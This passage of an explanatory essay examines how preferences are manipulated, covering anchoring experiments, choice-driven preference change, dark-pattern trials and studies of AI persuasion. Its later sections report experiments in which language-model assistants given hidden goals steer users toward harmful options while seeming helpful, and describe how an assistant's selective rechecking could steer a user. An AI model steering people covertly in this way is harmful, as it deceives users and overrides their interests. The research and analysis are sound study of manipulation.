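The prices within each column make sense. Both groups offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and about 35% more for the rare wine than for the average one. An observer who saw only one student's prices would find nothing odd.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would consider anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one, and her digits are 25. She could reasonably accept or refuse the average wine at $25. If she happens to accept, she must then value the rare wine at more than $25 to stay consistent. If she remembered and respected all her earlier choices, she would never contradict herself, and she would get a perfect score on the consistency index that Choi and colleagues used in the Netherlands, whatever her first choice had been.

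Experience did not remove the effect. In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second sound. Some then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, the participants then named the payment they would need to hear sounds of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for 60. Everyone wanted more for longer sounds, but the gap between the groups did not close.

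The first number also affected people's prices more than later ones did. Ariely and colleagues had 44 students consider 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different sounds, in rising or falling order, and name their own price after each. By the last sound, everyone had seen all three numbers. Those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, although they had just considered 90, while those who had started at 90 asked for 63. If financial advice works the same way, whoever first tells Maria what a normal fee is has an advantage over anyone who later corrects that figure.

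Bidding against other people did not remove the effect of the starting price either. When students bid in groups of six to eight, the bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started from $1 kept asking for much more than groups that had started from 10 cents. Maria's friends would likewise be a poor check on her judgement if the same seller had advised them all.

The arbitrariness had limits. In a version of the experiment with longer sounds and higher payments, participants also ranked the sound against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. The starting number changed the price they asked for but not where they ranked the sound. The number seems to have affected the dollar value they put on the annoyance more than how much the sound annoyed them.

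This suggests a way to examine a consistent preference. Suppose Maria has $100,000 in savings and a seller has persuaded her that a 2% fee is ordinary. Her choices among funds may all fit that belief. Her assistant could instead ask what else she would spend $2,000 a year on, and find that she would not sacrifice a holiday for anything the fund offers. The seller must not have influenced the comparison. Ariely and colleagues could shift even a trade-off that did not involve money. They changed how people weighed listening to the sound against drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade by starting them from a different duration.

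### Weaker results in later experiments

Attempts to repeat the effect on prices have had mixed results. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis ran a similar product experiment with students in a laboratory. In the original, the correlation between the digits and the prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the repeat, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 when 79 students named selling prices, and was close to zero for all six products when 78 others named buying prices. The researchers used computer-generated random numbers and some different goods, which might explain the weaker result, but if so, the effect is not very robust.

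Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with the 30-second sound and found a percentage gap about half as large as the original, which they could not distinguish from zero. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, object that the repeat was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Nearly half of its prices were 10 cents or less, so a low starting number had little room to push them down. Simonsohn also reports that he gets the effect every year with his own students, who make hypothetical offers.

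More recent work supports those who doubt the size of the effect. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, repeated an experiment in which a starting number had raised bids by 31%. They designed their version to have a 96% chance of detecting a real effect, compared with 46% in the original, and estimated an increase of 3.4%, with a margin of error from a 3.4% decrease to a 10% increase. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, finds a large effect across the literature, but also evidence that the effect is weaker or absent when the number is random or participants have incentives.

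The gap between $16 and $56 for a keyboard is therefore a poor guide to how far a random number moves real purchases. But a seller would not pick his number at random, and Maria may take it as information, so the failures with random numbers give less reassurance about the effect of his number. The idea that consistency can hide an arbitrary start requires only that something, not necessarily social security digits, can move a first choice and that later choices follow it.

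### How a choice becomes a preference

Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, propose that people adjust what they like to fit what they have already chosen. The classic evidence comes from a 1956 experiment by Brehm, in which people rated some products, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower.

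Critics pointed out that the first ratings were imprecise. Someone who gives two snacks the same score may still like one slightly more. She will tend to choose that one and rate it higher the second time, although her taste has not changed. Sharot and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to choose between holiday destinations that they could not see. The experimenters had assigned the "choices" at random, so the choices could not reveal an existing taste. Participants still rated a destination higher after they believed they had chosen it.

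People will even defend a choice they did not make, which psychologists call choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick their favourite jam in a taste test and then secretly switched the jars. Participants then justified preferring the jam they had turned down. Hornsby and Love take this as a sign that people often work out their reasons from what they believe they chose. They also cite a 2018 paper by Strandberg and colleagues, which reported that false beliefs of this kind can lastingly change political attitudes. If the nephew told Maria that she had picked his fund last year, her sincere explanation of why would be weak evidence that she had picked it.

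Hornsby and Love turned their proposal into a mathematical model. It describes each option by its attributes, such as a beer's taste and the colour of its label, and a person's preference as an ideal point among them. The distance between option *i* and that ideal is

dᵢ = √(Σⱼ wⱼ(oᵢⱼ − pⱼ)²)

where *oᵢⱼ* is the option's value on attribute *j*, *pⱼ* is the person's ideal value and *wⱼ* is how much attention she pays to that attribute. She usually picks the option nearest her ideal, with the same kind of random noise as in Boltzmann rationality. After each choice, the model shifts both the ideal point and the attention weights in whatever direction would have made that choice more likely.

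In their simulation, an artificial consumer chose 10,000 times between two types of product that were alike on one attribute and different on the other. Its ideal product began exactly midway between the two types, so chance decided its early choices. Each choice moved its ideal a little towards the type it had picked, and it came to pay more attention to the attribute on which the types differed. It ended with a strong preference for one type, although its original tastes favoured neither, and another run could just as easily have produced the opposite preference.

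The simulation shows that the mechanism could work, but its design lets a preference become fixed easily. The simulated consumer chose the option it currently liked better in about 95% of rounds, so even a tiny lead was enough to keep it choosing the same type. It also got no feedback from the products, whereas Maria would eventually see what her fund earned. Hornsby and Love accept that real preferences are unlikely to become so extreme, because real options overlap more and events such as an empty shelf push people to try something else.

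A nephew could deliberately guide Maria's first few investments, rather than leave them to chance, and then stop. By this account, her later choices would strengthen the preference he had started. A learning system with data on only those later choices might estimate her preference accurately but have no evidence of where it came from. Hornsby and Love raise a similar worry about recommender systems, which offer people more of what they chose before while their tastes narrow to match.

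### A vote for the candidate who likes cats

To test the idea on opinions people already held, Hornsby and Love asked Americans to vote for one of two fictional candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether he preferred cats or dogs. The two candidates then revealed opposing positions on abortion, immigration or trade, which the researchers had assigned at random. The 953 participants marked their own view on a scale from 1 to 100, where higher numbers meant more agreement with the right-wing position.

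| Participants | Median view if their candidate was left-wing | Median view if their candidate was right-wing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 56 |
| Democrats | 31.5 | 40 |
| Republicans | 49.5 | 82 |

The medians make the effect look larger than it was. A randomly chosen participant whose candidate turned out to be right-wing had about a 56% chance of giving a more right-wing answer than a randomly chosen participant from the other group. A 50% chance would mean no effect. The difference among Democrats was not statistically significant. The question asked participants how far they agreed with "your candidate's newly revealed opinion", so some may have been showing loyalty to their choice without changing their minds.

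Participants answered moments after voting, so it is unclear whether any change lasted the day. How long a change lasts matters as much to an observer as how large it is. If an AI system talks Maria into an opinion that fades within a week, she will give a different answer when asked again a week later, and the ordinary test can detect the inconsistency. If she acts on the opinion in the meantime and her choices reinforce it, her second answer will match her first. Hornsby and Love cite research in which choices had a long-lasting effect on preferences, and a study of 283,000 British shoppers who became more likely to repeat a purchase the more often they had already repeated it. However, the shoppers may have been learning which products suited them or forming habits.

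### What a steady answer is worth

In the earlier invented example of repeated flips, three steady answers lowered the probability that someone was manipulating Maria from 5% to about 0.1%. That calculation assumed that all manipulators steer choices and that their victims flip 80% of the time. Suppose instead that half of manipulators change the preference itself, and that the victims of this half become as steady as the steadiest ordinary people, who flip 10% of the time.

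Of 1,000 people in Maria's position, 25 would then have a manipulator who steers their choices and 25 a manipulator who has changed what they want. About 350 of the 950 unmanipulated people would give the same answer in all three tests, as would 18 of the 25 with changed preferences, but almost certainly none of the 25 being steered. The probability of manipulation among the people who pass is therefore 18 out of 368, or about 5%, the same as before the tests. If every manipulator changed preferences, it would rise to about 9%, and consistent answers would be weak evidence of manipulation.

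These figures depend on how common each kind of manipulation is, which nobody has measured. They do show that an assistant trusting consistent choices will miss the thorough nephew's manipulation, even though it catches the clumsy nephew's. Goldin and Reck's reliance on consistent choosers has the same weakness.

An observer can look for a change over time instead. If Maria refused expensive funds for twenty years and has chosen them in every setting since her nephew began to visit, the change is worth investigating even though her recent choices are consistent. But she may also have retired, read a book about investing or grown fonder of her nephew, and any of these could explain the change.

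### Preferences from ordinary outside causes

If an outside cause were enough to make a preference false, few genuine preferences would remain. Maria may dislike high fees because her mother taught her to be thrifty. She did not choose her mother, and she was too young to assess the lesson. Her thrift has guided her decisions ever since, however the options were framed and whoever she was with, and hardly anyone would say that it is not really hers. Schools, friends and books also give people stable preferences that they would not otherwise have had.

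This is a good reply to anyone who would discount a preference merely because someone else caused it. The cause still matters, though, because a mother who explains what fees cost over thirty years influences her daughter differently from a nephew who lies about them. The distinction is harder to draw in childhood, since parents form many of their children's tastes by habit and example long before the children can weigh reasons.

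One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the person would keep the preference after learning how she acquired it. A student who learned that her social security number had influenced how much she would pay for a keyboard would probably want to reconsider. Maria would probably stay thrifty if reminded of her mother's influence. If she learned that her nephew earned a commission and had misled her about fees, she might abandon the fund or say she has come to like it anyway.

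Maria's answer would deserve some weight, but it could not settle the matter alone. People in the jam experiment gave reasons for a choice they had never made, and a nephew who has had months to influence her could prepare her to forgive the commission. The assistant can still tell her what it knows about the commission and the fees and let her reconsider, without first deciding whether her present preference is her own.

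## Can a controlled comparison show that an interface or an AI system changed a choice?

An online seller of funds can test whether putting the fees in small print increases sales by showing that page to a random half of his customers, showing the others a page with the fees at the top, and comparing the sales. He does not have to interpret any one customer's answers. Researchers have used this method to measure how much manipulative websites and AI systems change what people choose.

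### What random assignment adds

We can see how a customer responds to one page, but not how the same customer would have responded to the other. Simply comparing sales from the two pages means comparing different people, who may also differ in other ways. The seller who showed his flattering brochure only to keen clients seemed to have swayed 60% of clients, but he hadn't swayed any. If a coin toss decides which page each customer sees, keen customers will be about equally common in both groups. A difference in sales too large to be due to chance must then come from the page.

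Observation alone had not settled whether "dark patterns", website designs that trick users or wear them down, change people's choices. By 2020, researchers had documented how common these designs were in the United States and Europe. Strahilevitz (2022) told California's privacy regulator in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* that their popularity suggests they work but does not prove it. Firms might be copying one another, or using the designs on customers who would have bought anyway.

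### Signing up for a dubious service

Strahilevitz had already tested the designs in an experiment with Jamie Luguri, reported in an article also called *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021). They offered a dubious service to a large sample of adults, weighted to resemble Americans who use the internet, and randomly gave each person a plain page, a mildly manipulative one or an aggressive one. Both manipulative pages made declining harder than accepting, and the aggressive one added more obstacles. About 11% of people signed up on the plain page, 26% on the mild one and 42% on the aggressive one.

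These figures also show how many of the sign-ups were due to the design. Suppose that the mild page deterred nobody, so that everyone who would have signed up on the plain page would have signed up on the mild one too. Because the groups were alike, about 11 in every 100 people who saw the mild page would have signed up anyway. The other 15 of its 26 sign-ups were due to the design. If *p₀* is the sign-up rate on the plain page and *p₁* the rate on the manipulative one, then

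share of sign-ups due to the design = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

| Page | Signed up | Would have signed up on the plain page | Share of sign-ups due to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 26% | 11% | 58% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 11% | 74% |

Goldin and Reck needed the same assumption for their pension figures, that the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. The assumption is less plausible for the aggressive page, because Luguri and Strahilevitz found that the aggressive designs provoked a strong backlash and the mild ones did not. If the aggressive page put off 5 of the 11 people in every 100 who would have accepted a plain offer, only 6 of its 42 sign-ups would have happened anyway, and the design would be responsible for the other 36, or 86%. The percentages in the table are therefore minimums, apart from sampling error.

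The calculation does not identify which people signed up because of the design. If Maria signed up on the mild page, there is at least a 58% chance that she would have declined on the plain one, but her sign-up would look the same either way. Knowing more about her could change the estimate, since less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild designs, but it still would not show whether the design changed her choice. If a regulator made the firm refund every customer who signed up on the mild page, up to 42 in every 100 refunds could go to people who would have signed up anyway.

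### Ticket fees at the checkout

People in an experiment may sign up carelessly because they do not expect to live with the result. In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed an experiment on people spending their own money. StubHub, a website for reselling event tickets, charges buyers a fee of 15% of the ticket price plus any delivery costs. In August 2015 it was showing the full price from the start. For less than two weeks, it hid the fees from a randomly selected half of its American visitors until they reached the checkout. Several million people took part.

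People who saw the fees late were about 14% more likely to buy than those who saw them early, and spent about 21% more. Blake and colleagues withheld the underlying purchase rates to protect business information, but the 14% difference means that for every 100 purchases with fees shown early, there were 114 with fees shown late. If showing the fees late deterred nobody from buying, 14 of those 114 purchases, or about 12%, would not have happened had the fees been shown early.

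That 12% leaves out people who would have bought a ticket anyway but chose a more expensive one. A customer willing to spend $100 might pick a seat listed at $100 and discover at checkout that it costs $115. She could go back and find one listed at about $87, which would cost $100 with the fee, but some people will not bother or will not want to give up the seat they chose.

Going by the figures for sales and spending, the average purchase cost about 6% more (1.21 / 1.14) when the fees came late. Blake and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the effect on people who would have bought either way, because they expect the extra buyers to care less about the event and choose cheaper seats, which would pull the average down. They can't separate the two groups because they never see what a particular customer would have bought if the fees had appeared at the other stage.

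StubHub assigned each browser to one of the two versions, so someone who used a phone and a laptop might have seen both. An earlier experiment on the site, in 2012, avoided this by varying the fees from event to event, and the results were similar.

Disclosing a fee late does not always raise sales. Blake and colleagues cite a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid a surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More customers started a purchase, but more also dropped out when they saw the full price, and total demand did not change. The late surcharge could still have changed individual choices, if it led some customers to buy and stopped an equal number from buying.

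### Assistants with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial of AI assistants with 233 people. Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. In each scenario they rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

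All the assistants used the language model GPT-4o. One had instructions to help the user without bias. Another had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics.

In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the neutral assistant and 61.4% with the one that had only a hidden goal. (The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3%.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 12.8% and 42.3%. The list of tactics made little difference to these rates, so someone could build such an assistant without knowing much psychology.

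By the same calculation as for the websites, the hidden goal caused at least 54% of the harmful financial switches with that assistant, or 43% using the abstract's figures. These shares depend on how the neutral assistant behaved, and Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that it may have had its own biases. Every participant talked to an assistant, so the trial measures the effect of the hidden goal, but not how many people would have changed their ratings after thinking on their own for ten minutes.

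The researchers could call options good or harmful because participants chose for an imaginary user. In the financial scenarios, the script stated that user's needs and budget, so a tracker that cost more than the budget was a bad choice by definition. The experimenters supplied the preferences instead of inferring them, which avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Maria's assistant has no such script. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so a participant who gave in to the assistant lost nothing.

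Asking the participants would not have reliably revealed the manipulation. In the financial scenarios, 87% of those who talked to the assistant that had a hidden goal but not the tactics considered it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. When the assistant also had the tactics, 29% mentioned such signs, so the tactics may have made its motive easier to notice without making it more effective.

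### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of four experiments, with 6,923 people, comparing AI systems with people who persuade professionally or competitively. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. With this group, the researchers could subtract changes that would have happened without any persuasion, which Sabour and colleagues could not do.

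Relative to that control, the AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, researched them for an average of eight paid hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Further coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, did not close the gap.

The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their length and speed. It normally replied almost at once with about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. This shows that the AI's advantage came from how much it could write, but not exactly how writing more helped. Hackenburg and colleagues think the reason is the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 when the AI was restricted.

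In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. The AI therefore affected what people did with real money, though the sums were small.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. The researchers had 2,782 participants rate the proposals again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a value too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation probably wouldn't give someone a lasting new preference, but repeated ones might, and many people talk to chatbots every week.

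### Why a proven effect is not yet manipulation

A good argument also changes choices. Suppose a doctor clearly explains a vaccine's benefits to a randomly chosen half of her patients, and more of them accept it than in the other half. The comparison shows that the explanation caused the difference, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation. The share of choices due to an influence is calculated the same way for the doctor's explanation as for a dark pattern.

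The size of the effect in the opinion trials does not show whether the persuasion was honest. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI to persuade by giving information, which could be honest if the information was accurate. But across the groups in the first two experiments, the total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, as the share of false claims they heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. A shift of 13 points could therefore come from true claims, false ones or a mixture, and asking the people who shifted would not reliably show which.

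A comparison between two frames also does not show which one distorts the choice. StubHub's experiment could equally show that displaying fees early stops people from buying tickets. Moving the fees had a similar effect in 2012, when the site normally showed them late, and in 2015, when it normally showed them early. The case against showing fees late therefore needs other evidence. Blake and colleagues found that customers who saw fees late were more likely to leave at the checkout and to go back to look at other listings, as people would if the price had surprised them. That is a reason to trust the choices people made when they could see the full price.

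In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind's Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) designed their trials to separate the influence from its effect. They distinguish process harm, which is undermining someone's reasoning even if the attempt fails, from outcome harm, which is a change in belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. They tested the company's model Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

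The model had a covert goal in both conversation conditions. In one it also had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques, and in the other it had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group instead read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, including by committing money.

The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed participants' beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used those techniques did not consistently predict how successful it was. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate the effects of manipulation from those of ordinary persuasion.

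Comparing the two conversations comes closer to doing so than comparing either with the cards, because the model had a covert goal and could talk in both. A stricter trial would also keep the facts the same and vary only the technique. In Maria's case, one version of a sales chat could state the fund's fees and returns plainly, and another could give the same figures while making her feel guilty about her nephew's career. Extra sales in the second version would be due to the guilt. Someone would still have to judge whether guilt about a nephew is a legitimate reason to buy a fund.

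### The test in European law

The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, combines questions about cause and technique. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The technique is meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
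- It causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be.

The Act requires both significant harm and a prohibited technique, so Akbulut and colleagues are only partly right to describe it as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, accordingly distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's ability to decide for themselves. A chatbot that changed thousands of minds with accurate, relevant arguments would fall outside the ban.

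A randomised trial most directly provides evidence of what people would otherwise have decided. Since the article protects groups as well as individuals, a regulator might be able to use the share of sign-ups caused by a design without identifying who signed up because of it. Evidence of the technique would have to come from elsewhere, such as the system's instructions or records of its conversations. In Sabour and colleagues' trial, the hidden scoring system would be far better evidence of a manipulative technique than the 61.4% figure.

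Harm is the hardest condition to test experimentally. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically cause participants real harm, so they measure smaller effects and hope that these indicate the risk of larger ones. For example, someone who buys an overpriced fitness tracker has probably not suffered significant harm, but someone who moves her life savings into a bad fund may have.

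The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the penalties for breaking it since 2 August 2025. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means. The ban covers only AI systems, so it could apply to the fund's sales chatbot but not to Maria's nephew if he relied on small print and family visits.

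### An assistant that asks again

Maria's assistant has only one person to study, but it could randomly vary how and when it presents her decisions. Each time a fund comes up, it could toss a coin to decide where to show the fees. It cannot choose when the nephew visits, but it could randomly choose whether to raise a financial question during his visit or the day after. Any consistent difference in her answers would then be due to the layout or the timing, not to the nephew's habit of calling when she already feels like investing.

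This would take far more decisions than she is likely to make. Suppose she accepts 60% of offers with the fees in small print and 40% with the fees at the top. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the assistant would need about 95 offers of each kind. Even then, it would learn only how the layout affects her on average. She may move her life savings only once, and the average would not show what decided that choice.

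It could instead offer her the same choice twice, but her second answer would depend partly on her first. If she remembers agreeing, she may agree again to be consistent, or come to like the fund because she thinks she chose it. She may also think the question was repeated because the assistant disapproves, and change her answer to please it. Waiting two weeks, as Russo and colleagues did, reduces the effect of memory but leaves more time for her circumstances to change.

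Waiting to see whether a change of mind lasts also doesn't distinguish manipulation from good advice. If Maria's enthusiasm for the fund disappears within a month, her nephew may have manipulated her, or she may have forgotten a sound argument. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the human debaters' influence on opinion faded, and so did the AI's.

No wording of the second question would be neutral either. Asking "Are you sure?", for example, suggests that she shouldn't be.

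Repeating a question can decide the result. Suppose Maria has no settled preference and is equally likely to say yes or no each time. The assistant distrusts her nephew, so it accepts a refusal immediately but checks every agreement by asking again. She will buy the fund only if she says yes twice, so her chance of buying falls from 50% to 25%, or to 12.5% with two checks. The assistant might sincerely believe it was only making sure, but it would be steering her away from the fund as effectively as many manipulators could steer her towards it.

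To avoid this, the assistant should decide, before she answers, when it will ask again and what it will do if the answers differ. Otherwise it can keep whichever answer it prefers. It should also check refusals as often as agreements.

Some tests would require the assistant to do what it is supposed to prevent. To find out whether small print makes Maria overlook fees, it would sometimes have to give her small print, and if she does overlook them, she may buy a fund that she would otherwise have refused. The results would also be a record of her weaknesses, with the dangers that Gorman and Armstrong describe. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary purchases and told participants about the deception afterwards. The assistant could limit its tests to practice decisions or small purchases that she can cancel, although she might be more careful with her savings than with either.

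Telling Maria about the tests in advance would make her more alert and so change the behaviour the tests are meant to measure. That is a drawback for research, but being more alert probably helps her decide what to do with her savings, and knowing about the tests lets her refuse them. She could also tell the assistant which of two conflicting answers to follow, or ask it to leave the money where it is until she has talked to someone who earns nothing from her decision.
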